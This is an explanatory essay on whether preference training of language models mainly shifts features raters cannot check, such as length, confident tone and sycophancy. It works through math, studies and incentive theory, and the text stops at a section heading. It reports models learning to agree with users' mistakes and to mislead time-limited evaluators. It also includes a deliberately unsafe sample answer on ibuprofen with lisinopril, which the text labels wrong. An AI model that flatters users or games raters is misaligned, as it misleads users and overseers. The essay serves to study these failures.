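# Does preference training mostly change what raters cannot check?

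## What does preference training reward, and what can a rater check?

Preference optimization is a late stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to produce answers that raters prefer. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it on written examples of good answers. After that, they collect pairs of answers, have a rater (a person or another model) pick the better answer in each pair, and adjust the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. The best-known form of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

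Developers rely on raters because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The rater's choice is used as a proxy for quality, but it can miss quality in systematic ways. This gave preference training a poor reputation around 2023. Nathan Lambert recalls in *Lecture 9* of a course on the subject that critics called it "just style transfer", meaning that it changed how answers looked but not their substance. A more precise complaint is that training mostly changes features whose worth a rater cannot verify, such as length, hedging, confident tone, framing and choice of emphasis, and does less for the qualities a rater can confirm. Lambert thinks the field has partly outgrown the "just style" charge, since open training recipes such as Tülu 3 report gains in mathematics and coding from the preference stage.

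### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a user who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee and wants an answer of no more than 80 words. The model produces two answers.

Answer A: "A few doses are usually all right if your kidneys are healthy. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, together with lisinopril, can strain the kidneys, so ask a pharmacist before using it for more than a few days."

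Answer B: "Yes, this is completely safe. Ibuprofen works on inflammation, while lisinopril works on blood vessels, so the two do not interfere. Take 400 mg three times a day, 1,200 mg in total, always with food and a full glass of water. Your knee should feel better within a few days, and you can continue for as long as you need it."

Answer B is wrong because ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective and the combination can harm the kidneys. A rater without medical training may still prefer Answer B.

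Raters vary a good deal. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt and agreed with one another about 73% of the time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what the user wanted. More recent projects require more of raters. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an open dataset from Nvidia, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgements per pair of answers on a six-step scale, each with a justification of a sentence or two. They encouraged raters to search the web, barred them from using language models, and recruited people with relevant degrees for science questions and people with work experience for code.

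Raters seldom spend long on a pair. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two pieces of legal work, although the instructions allowed up to 20. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed about seven minutes for a pair of long answers to deliberately hard questions. OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) put the time to compare two short summaries at a minute and a half, after two and a half minutes of reading.

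The rater's choice then has to become a number. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score of an answer, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. This probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to assign scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected.

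The label does not record the rater's reasons. One rater may choose answer B for its practical dosing advice and another because it is confidently worded, but both choices produce the same label. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser. They let raters add annotations to each comparison but used only the final verdicts (better, worse or equal) for training.

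With a reward model in hand, developers train the language model to score well without straying too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The policy $\pi$ is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers, and the base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the same model before preference optimization. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{base}}$. It is the average, over answers from $\pi$, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. The number $\beta$ sets the optimization pressure. A large $\beta$ weakens the KL penalty, so training can raise the score further. The penalty is needed because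 the score is only a proxy, and a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes the usual result of too much pressure, in which the score keeps rising while the model's real usefulness rises for a time and then falls.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

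Preference training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its score. If the base policy produces answers A and B equally often and B scores one point higher, then B's share of the two rises to 73% at $\beta = 1$ and to 95% at $\beta = 3$. The increase is the same whether or not B earned its extra point by being right. The next section uses this formula to derive how far each feature of the answers moves.

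Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains toward the same optimum without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) solved the equation above for the score. Apart from a term that depends only on the question, $r$ equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of this one, so a large value in their paper means weak pressure.) The extra term cancels when two answers to the same question are compared, so the Bradley-Terry formula can use these log-ratios in place of scores. DPO can then train the model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

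In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest. The language model gets no further training, and raising N increases the optimization pressure. In Nakano and colleagues' tests, raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, against 58% for a model trained by reinforcement learning on the reward model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the KL distance between the best-of-N policy and the base policy is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 3.2 for 64 answers.

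Current pipelines mix these methods with others. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, goes through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result. Much of the DPO stage involves no rater. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the pairs treat a large model's answer as better and a much smaller model's answer as worse. GPT-4.1 judges other pairs, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the two kinds of data bring complementary gains. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement with a user at the expense of accuracy, more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed high through the next stage. The preference stage therefore still matters in pipelines that also use program-checked rewards.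 According to Wang and colleagues, one reason developers keep it is that no rule can verify whether a story has pace or originality.

### Checkable qualities, persuasive cues and unseen properties

A rater with three minutes, no medical training and no browser can confirm that both answers about ibuprofen address the question, that both stay under 80 words, and that three doses of 400 mg make 1,200 mg. These are checkable qualities. The rater also notices that answer B is longer, offers a mechanism and says "completely safe". These features are persuasive cues, which affect the rating even though the rater cannot verify the medical soundness they seem to signal. Neither answer asks whether the user also takes a diuretic, as many people on lisinopril do, which would further increase the danger to the kidneys. This omission is an unseen property, because it makes both answers worse but the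 rater neither notices nor scores it.

Raters can easily see how long and how confident an answer is, but they cannot check whether the extra sentences contain anything true and useful or whether the evidence supports the tone. Yang and colleagues ran into this problem when they had lawyers compare legal work that a model had written at three levels of quality. The better work was also longer. In 300 further comparisons, they regenerated the weaker document to make it the longer one. About 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better work was associated with length. This estimate assumes that extra length helps a good document as much as brevity hurts it. Yang and colleagues decline to call the whole effect a bias, because careful legal work deals with edge cases and that takes space. To find out whether the added paragraphs are needed, a lawyer has to work through the law.

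Raters' explanations do not reliably show what moved their ratings either. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Nvidia researchers told raters to judge substance and then had a language model sort their written justifications. Only 5.9% mentioned style. This may show that the instructions worked, but a rater can also write "more complete" about an answer that differs mainly in being longer.

None of these labels belongs to a property for good. They depend on the rater's time, expertise and sources, as the ibuprofen answers show:

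| Feature of the answers | Three minutes, no sources | With a web search | A pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay under 80 words | Checkable | Checkable | Checkable |
| B gives an exact daily dose | Persuasive cue | Checkable against the package label | Checkable |
| B says "completely safe" | Persuasive cue | Checkable, if the search finds the interaction | Checkable |
| Neither asks about diuretics | Unseen | Unseen, unless a page happens to mention it | Checkable |

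A time limit alone can keep a rater from checking an answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three things that people tend to conflate when they talk about "reward": whether an answer is correct, what a time-limited person says about it, and the automatic score that training maximizes. Their evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. On programming problems the evaluators had ten minutes, and in a pilot study they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, compared with about 34 in the benchmark. Those few simple tests would miss a bug that appears only on very large inputs, which the full set of tests can catch.

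Quoting sources makes only part of an answer easier to check. Nakano and colleagues had their model quote web pages to support its answers, reasoning that a rater can judge whether a passage supports a claim much more easily than whether the claim is true. They also warned that this rewards cherry-picking, because raters see the passages the model selected but not the ones it left out. Raters therefore can't tell whether the selection was fair.

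### Two versions of the claim

The stronger claim is that most of the change produced by preference optimization is in persuasive cues. Training runs where checkable qualities account for more than half of the change are evidence against this claim, and if such runs are typical, it is false. The weaker claim is that the harder a quality is to check, the larger the share of the change that is in persuasive cues instead. Testing this takes more than one before-and-after measurement, because it requires comparing two conditions that differ in how well raters can check, such as the same questions with and without sources. If persuasive cues account for an equal or smaller share of the change when checking is harder, that is evidence against the weaker claim.

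The share claim and the comparison claim can each be true without the other. Suppose cues account for 20% of the change on programming tasks with good tests and 45% on medical advice. Then the comparison claim is true, but the share claim is false for both kinds of task. If cues accounted for 70% in both, the share claim would be true and the comparison claim false.

Several findings that seem like support are too weak on their own. Longer answers after training are weak evidence until one knows what else changed and what the added text contains. Rater mistakes matter for either claim only if they are systematic, which is a separate question from how often they occur. Random mistakes add noise to the scores but favour no feature. If the base policy already respects nearly every word limit, it has almost no room to improve there, so cues will account for a large share of the change however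 carefully raters check. Properties that raters do not see earn no score of their own, so training can shift them only as a by-product of something else, and a study that measures only length and accuracy will miss the shift.

### A common unit for "mostly"

Length is measured in words and accuracy in percentage points, so a researcher has to put both on a single scale to say which changed more. There are two reasonable ways to do this.

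In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain from training was independent of answer length. They sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average score before and after training within each band. They then averaged those gains, weighted by the number of answers in each band, and divided the result by the total gain. If the average score rises by 0.8 points overall but by only 0.2 within bands, a quarter of the gain is independent of length and three quarters is associated with the shift to longer answers. The method needs answers of similar length from before and after training. Two of their three settings had few such answers, so they added runs with a heavier penalty to keep the model closer to its starting point.

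This unit stays close to what training maximizes, but it gives no weight to any property the reward model ignores. The share associated with length includes any useful content in the longer answers. The remainder combines accuracy with tone, formatting and everything else, so a small share for length does not imply a large share for checkable quality.

Alternatively, a researcher can measure each change in standard deviations of the base policy, by subtracting the average before training from the average after and dividing by the standard deviation among the base policy's own answers. If answers averaged 150 words with a standard deviation of 50 and now average 200, length has moved by one unit. If accuracy rose from 60% to 65%, it has moved by about 0.1, because a right-or-wrong measure at 60% has a standard deviation of 0.49. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019),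 an early OpenAI paper on preference training, scaled its reward the same way, to mean 0 and variance 1 over the base policy's answers. Standard deviations also work for properties the rater missed, provided the researcher can measure them. But the total depends on which properties a study measures, so a study with ten overlapping measures of tone and one of accuracy will find that tone changed most.

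The share claim can be true of a model in one unit and false in the other. Suppose training raises length by one standard deviation and each of four checkable qualities by 0.4. Suppose also that reward rises by one point per standard deviation of length and by 0.4 points per standard deviation of each quality. Length then makes up 38% of the change measured in standard deviations (1 of 2.6), but 61% measured in reward (1 point of 1.64).

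## Why does training move some features more than others?

Preference training changes features such as tone and accuracy only indirectly, by multiplying the probability of whole answers by $e^{\beta r}$. A feature becomes more common when the answers that have it gain more probability than the answers that lack it. To explain sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derived an exact formula for the size of that change. The formula applies to any feature with a limited range.

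### From whole answers to single features

Let $g(x,y)$ be a number that describes answer $y$ to question $x$. It could be the answer's length in words, or 1 if the answer sounds confident and 0 if it does not. Write $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}$ for an average over the base policy's answers to one question. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the reweighted answers need a common divisor, $Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]$. The average of $g$ after training is then

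$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[g\,e^{\beta r}\big]}{Z}$$

Subtracting the average before training and putting both terms over $Z$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[g\,e^{\beta r}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

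The numerator in the middle is the definition of a covariance. It is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to have larger weights, negative when they tend to have smaller ones, and zero when the two are unrelated. Under weak optimization pressure, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$ and $Z$ is close to 1, which leaves a simpler rule:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] \approx \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g, r)$$

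For the two ibuprofen answers, the approximation is close at $\beta = 1$ but far off at $\beta = 3$. The base policy writes A and B equally often, B scores one point higher, and only B says "completely safe", so the covariance between that phrase and the score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. At $\beta = 1$ the approximation predicts a rise of 25 percentage points, and the true rise is 23 points, from 50% to 73%. At $\beta = 3$ it predicts a rise of 75 points, which would put the phrase in an impossible 125% of answers. The true rise is 45 points.

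All of this concerns answers to a single question. For a set of questions, the change is the average of the changes on each. Differences in score between questions, such as medical answers generally scoring lower than cooking answers, do not affect this average.

Best-of-N selection follows a similar formula, except that the rank of an answer replaces its score. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. Shapira and colleagues prove that selection changes the average of $g$ by

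$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big)$$

Suppose a feature occurs in every answer that scores above the median and in no other. Picking the best of two answers raises its frequency from 50% to 75%, and picking the best of four raises it to 94%, because the winner lacks the feature only if all the candidates come from the bottom half. Best-of-N produces the same rise however small the score gap between the halves, whereas with a gap of a hundredth of a point, training at $\beta = 1$ would move the feature by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A cue that barely affects the score can therefore determine which candidate wins when nothing else separates them.

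### Weight, spread and correlation

The covariance also explains why features differ. As a first description of a reward model, suppose that the score is a weighted sum of features, $r = \sum_j w_j f_j$. The covariance of feature $i$ with the score then splits into two terms:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, r) = w_i\,\mathrm{Var}(f_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, f_j)$$

The reward weight $w_i$ is the number of points the score gains when feature $i$ goes up by one unit and everything else stays the same. Checkable qualities and persuasive cues have nonzero weights, while an unseen property has a weight of zero.

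The variance measures how much the base policy's answers to the same question differ in the feature. For a yes/no feature that occurs at rate $p$, it equals $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a rate of 50%, about 0.05 at 95% and zero at 100%. Training can only select among answers that the base policy already gives some probability, so it can't change the feature much when nearly all those answers are alike. Shapira and colleagues point out that this can protect a model from sycophancy, because if the base policy gives the same answer whatever the user believes, training has almost no agreement to amplify.

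The second term covers correlation with other features that affect the score. Training changes unseen properties through these correlations. Rewarding length will make the warning about diuretics more common if the base policy's longer answers include it more often, and rewarding confidence will make it rarer if the policy's confident answers tend to leave it out.

Training can also make a cue more common when raters do not care about it, if the cue is correlated with something they reward. Suppose half of the base policy's answers sound confident, and 70% of the confident answers are accurate, compared with 50% of the others. Raters catch every error, an accurate answer scores two points more than an inaccurate one, and tone has no effect on the score. At $\beta = 1$, training still raises the share of confident answers from 50% to 57%. A researcher who saw only that rise might wrongly conclude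 that raters had rewarded confidence.

The split also explains why the two units in the previous section gave different results for the same model. Dividing the approximate change in a feature by its standard deviation gives $\beta$ times the standard deviation of the score times the feature's correlation with the score. The first two factors are the same for every feature, so under weak pressure the features that correlate most strongly with the score move the most in standard deviations. For independent features, the change in standard deviations is proportional to the number of points that one standard deviation of the feature adds to the score, and the contribution to the reward gain is proportional to the square of that number. Squaring increases the largest number's share of the total, which is why length made up 38% of the movement in the earlier example but 61% of the reward gain.

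### Poor checking and lack of room

A small example with two independent yes/no features, confident tone and accuracy, and $\beta = 1$ shows how the difficulty of checking a feature affects how much training moves it. Half of the base policy's answers have a confident tone, which adds 0.5 points to the score. An error lowers the score by 2 points if raters notice it and has no effect if they miss it. The reward model cannot distinguish noticed errors from missed ones, so it subtracts the average penalty of $2q$ for every error, where $q$ is the share of errors that raters notice.

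With independent features and a score that adds up, the exact formula reduces to

$$p_{\text{after}} = \frac{p\,e^{\beta w}}{p\,e^{\beta w} + 1 - p}$$

where $p$ is the feature's rate before training and $w$ is its reward weight.

| Errors that raters notice | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Rise in accuracy | Rise in confident tone | Tone's share of the change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
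| 20% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 57% |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 27% |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 55% |

When raters miss most errors, tone accounts for more than half of the change. When they catch every error, its share drops to about a quarter, but it returns to 55% if the base policy was already accurate 95% of the time. Poor checking and a base policy with little room to improve can therefore produce almost the same pattern, and a single before-and-after comparison isn't enough to distinguish them.

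Changes in odds can be compared across different starting rates, because the formula above multiplies the odds of a feature by $e^{\beta w}$ whatever its starting rate. When raters notice every error, the odds of an accurate answer go up about 7.4 times whether accuracy began at 60% or at 95%. When they notice a fifth of the errors, the odds go up only 1.5 times. A small gain from a high starting point can also matter a lot to users. In the last row of the table, accuracy rises by only four percentage points, but the share of wrong answers falls from 5% to 0.7%. A researcher testing the comparison claim should therefore compare conditions with similar starting rates or report changes in odds.

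Training improves accuracy less if the reward model learns which errors raters notice, perhaps because those errors are in arithmetic and the others are in obscure citations. The reward model then takes 2 points off for the noticeable errors and nothing for the rest. With $q$ = 0.2, accuracy rises by 0.04, compared with 0.09 when the reward model cannot tell the errors apart. Raters would also miss 97% of the remaining errors, up from 80% before training.

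In the table, confident tone rises by 0.12 in every row. With $\beta$ fixed and the features independent, poor checking reduces the gain in accuracy but does not increase the gain in tone. It does increase the gain in tone if developers instead train until the policy reaches a given KL distance from the base policy. With perfect checking and a starting accuracy of 60%, the policy in the example reaches a KL distance of 0.29. If raters notice only a fifth of the errors, training must optimize more strongly to reach the same distance, with $\beta$ at about 2.7. Tone then rises by 0.29 and accuracy by 0.21. Under a fixed distance the two features compete, much as tasks compete for a worker's limited effort in the economic models that the next section describes.

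### A test on users' mistaken beliefs

Shapira and colleagues tested the covariance result on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and says they think so but aren't sure. Let $g$ be 1 if the model agrees with the user's mistake and 0 if it corrects it. Under weak pressure, training makes agreement more common on a given prompt if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

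If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters well, that gap in average scores equals the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. This average can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat a correcting answer 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only once in a thousand comparisons. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds is about −0.33 because the few that raters strongly reject outweigh the many they mildly prefer. Weak optimization would therefore reduce agreement.

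To see how often the gap favours agreement in practice, Shapira and colleagues had a model generate 128 answers per prompt. They instructed it to support the user's view in 64 of them and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. The questions came from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA (which is built around common misconceptions) and other benchmarks. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's earlier reply ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). Three public reward models then scored the answers. These models had between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, and all were trained on human comparisons.

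The three reward models scored agreement higher on average than correction on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and favoured correction on the rest. The rate for agreement was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier reply. It differed little between the models, so the larger ones were no better.

Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-N selection to a different language model's answers, using the same reward model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on those where correction had scored higher, as the gap in scores predicted.

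This result is not very surprising, because if a reward model prefers agreeing answers, selecting the answers it scores highest will usually produce more agreement. The experiment also showed that a gap measured on one model's answers carried over to another model's, although the answers used to measure the gap came from artificial instructions. Those instructions also make the 30 to 40% figure harder to interpret. A model told to support the user may write in a warmer and more assertive style, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect the reward models' style preferences. They did not control for length or strength of sentiment.

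They also compared the second language model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, and found the trained version more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This can happen even though most prompts favoured correction, because the overall change is an average of covariances, and a prompt counts for more if its gap is large or if the base policy was undecided between agreeing and correcting. However, the trained version was an existing open model, so parts of its training that the measured gaps do not capture may also have affected its behaviour. The section on framing and emphasis covers other evidence on sycophancy.

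Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters would favour agreement. An agreeing answer can feel more supportive, or the rater may share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They did not test this conjecture.

### Features that rise without being rewarded

The formulas so far assume that training reaches the ideal optimum. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, dropped that assumption. They considered a single training step of any kind and let $\omega$ be the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. The average of a trait $s$ then changes by

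$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

This is the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. The first term covers selection, where answers with the trait become more or less likely. The second covers any change in the trait's value for a fixed answer. It is zero for everything a reader can see in the text, since a 200-word answer has 200 words whichever version of the model wrote it. If training reaches the ideal optimum, $\omega$ equals $e^{\beta r}/Z$ and the equation becomes Shapira and colleagues' formula.

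The equation does not require the reward to depend on the trait. Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward does not target it but it rises or falls because it is correlated with whatever training favours. They compare this to a Soviet experiment in which the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness and, within a few generations, also got floppy ears and spotted coats.

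Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as $(36+22) \times 6$ with four options. Each prompt included a hint, such as "My guess is B," except in one condition with no hints. The model earned a reward of 1 for the right letter and 0 otherwise, whether or not it agreed with the hint. Over 100 updates, the researchers sampled eight responses to each of 16 new questions and made the better-scoring responses more likely. They varied how often the hints were right (10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time) and ran every condition three times.

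The sycophancy test used 512 other questions, each with two versions of the prompt that suggested different wrong answers. The score was how much more often the model chose a given wrong letter when the hint suggested it, so a model that ignores hints scores 0 and one that always copies them scores 1. When the training hints had been right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint. When they had been right 10 or 25% of the time, or when there had been no hints, the score ended close to zero.

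The covariance explains most of this pattern if the small model could not do the sums and began by guessing. When the hints are right half the time, a guess that matches the hint is right 50% of the time and one that doesn't is right about 17% of the time, so following the hint is positively correlated with reward. When the hints are right 25% of the time, both kinds of guess are right 25% of the time and the covariance is zero. When the hints are right 10% of the time, guesses that avoid the hint do better (30% against 10%), so training should teach the model to avoid it. Complete avoidance would have given a score of about −0.33, but the measured effect was near zero, so the model learned little avoidance in 100 updates.

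This experiment had no rater, and the reward checked every answer perfectly. The model still came to agree with users' mistakes, because agreement had been a useful shortcut during training. An increase in sycophancy alone therefore doesn't show that raters rewarded it, and better checking won't prevent every such increase. Copying hints that are usually right is sensible for a model that can't do arithmetic, and it became harmful only because all the hints in the test were wrong.

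In every condition Soubki and colleagues tested, the average estimate from the Price equation was within 0.033 of the measured change in sycophancy. But the equation is an identity, so this agreement mainly confirms that they sampled enough answers. Calculating $\omega$ also requires the updated model, and they describe the method as a way of accounting for past changes, not forecasting them.

A second experiment came closer to predicting how features would change. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on grade-school word problems and followed 15 features of its internal activity. Before training, they had chosen five features that correlated with correct answers, five that correlated with wrong answers and five that were unrelated to correctness. The features correlated with correct answers generally rose, those correlated with wrong answers generally fell, and the unrelated ones mostly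 stayed near their starting level. The initial correlation therefore predicted the direction of change but was a poor guide to its size. The features levelled off after about three to five of the 20 updates, while accuracy on the training problems kept improving, rising from 16% to 63% over the whole run.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to identify what causes traits to change during training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked the framework across several reinforcement learning pipelines. They hope that developers who know which pressure produces an unwanted trait can change that pressure.

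### Where the approximation breaks down

The simple rule, $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)$, is least reliable under strong pressure. In the example with confident tone and accuracy, when raters notice a fifth of the errors, the rule predicts a rise in accuracy of 0.10, and the exact formula gives 0.09. When they notice every error, the rule predicts a rise of 0.48, which would take accuracy from 60% to 108%, but the true rise is 0.32. The rule overestimates the rise because it uses the covariance under the base policy throughout, while the covariance under the current policy shrinks as accurate answers replace inaccurate ones.

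Rare answers with very high scores can even reverse the direction of change. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreeing answers all score 1, while correcting answers usually score 0 and occasionally score much more. Suppose the base policy agrees with the user half the time and 5% of its corrections score 5. Corrections then average only 0.25, so the simple rule predicts more agreement at any pressure. The exact results are quite different:

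| Method | Pressure | Answers that agree with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | None | 50% |
| Training | $\beta = 0.5$ | 51% |
| Training | $\beta = 1$ | 25% |
| Best-of-N | N = 4 | 85% |
| Best-of-N | N = 64 | 20% |

With four candidates, an excellent correction seldom appears, so an answer that agrees usually wins. With 64, at least one excellent correction appears about 80% of the time, and it beats everything else. The rare answers here were good, but they could just as easily exploit a flaw in the reward model, which would produce the rise and fall in usefulness that Lambert describes. Average scores on a few samples don't reveal this, because those samples rarely include the answers that strong selection favors.

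The reward model also introduces errors. Developers train it on a limited number of comparisons, and the raters' choices may not fit any single scale of scores. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which the raters' log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 on average, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores rate agreement slightly lower than correction. Lightly optimizing for those scores would therefore reduce agreement.

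Real training also departs from the ideal optimum. The derivation assumes that the answer probabilities for each question can be adjusted separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one can change its answers to others. In the arithmetic experiment, the model acquired a habit with hints that were right half the time and also showed it with hints that were always wrong.

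The departure is easiest to see with random rewards. If the reward has nothing to do with the answer, its expected covariance with every feature is zero, and an ideal optimizer would on average leave the model unchanged. Yet language models can improve at reasoning tasks when trained on random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) traces this partly to the starting model. In one experiment, two versions of the 7-billion-parameter open model OLMo 2 trained on the same answers and the same random rewards but learned different things. One version came from the end of pre-training, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, and the other had seen only 5 billion more tokens, from the next stage of training. The random rewards could not have determined which features training favoured, so in practice some of what changes depends on the model's earlier training and on how the optimizer updates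 it.

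## What do theories of hidden work predict?

Economists have for decades studied the similar problem of how to pay someone whose work the employer can only partly observe. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores as an example. Opponents argued that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Paying factory workers per item can likewise lead them to make more goods of lower quality, or to neglect the machines they share. In the paper's model, paying more for an easily measured task draws effort away from hard-to-measure tasks whenever the tasks compete for the worker's attention.

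The theory that workers neglect what their employer cannot measure is compatible with the claim that preference training mostly changes what raters cannot check, as long as unseen properties are kept separate from persuasive cues. A warning about diuretics earns no score, so the theory predicts that training will neglect it, as teachers neglect curiosity when they prepare students for a test. The phrase "completely safe" does earn a score. Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework also allows for such cues, because it includes activities that raise measured performance without being what the employer wants. They give the manipulation of accounting figures as an example, and also mention a teacher in South Carolina who passed her students answers to a statewide test in 1989.

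However, not all effort to raise a score is manipulation. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) distinguishes effort that improves the attributes an evaluator cares about from effort that improves only the features the evaluator scores. Either kind of effort can produce longer answers.

### When rewarding one task harms another

Holmstrom and Milgrom's result depends on how the tasks interact. Suppose a teacher puts effort $t_1$ into basic skills, which a test measures, and $t_2$ into higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. The best bonus per unit of measured performance is

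$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the school of a little more effort on each task. The terms in $C$ describe the teacher's personal cost of effort, and $C_{12}$ is positive if work on basic skills makes thinking harder to teach. The denominator reduces the bonus when the test is noisy (large $\sigma^2$) and the teacher dislikes risk (large $r$). The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of $t_2$ the teacher gives up for each extra unit of $t_1$, so the numerator is the value of the extra drilling minus the value of what it displaces.

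If $C_{12}$ is negative, work on basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, so the bonus increases the teaching of both. The sign of $C_{12}$ matters in much the same way as the correlations between features in the covariance result. Rewarding a measured task can help or harm an unmeasured one, and difficulty of measurement alone doesn't determine which.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be best when an essential task is impossible to measure and competes directly with a measurable one. Their example is a home builder whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose courtesy and attention to detail are not. The result holds only if people do some work without a bonus. The closest counterpart in preference training is weak optimization pressure, which keeps the model near a base policy that already writes usable answers.

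George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) concerns a performance measure that doesn't track how an action's value changes between situations. As Holmstrom and Milgrom describe Baker's model, the worker misallocates effort across situations, and the employer does better with weaker incentives than standard theory recommends. Confident tone has this problem because it is appropriate when the user asks for the capital of France but dangerous when the user asks about mixing two drugs. If raters can't tell which questions justify confidence, the reward model may credit it in both cases.

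### Goods that buyers cannot judge after use

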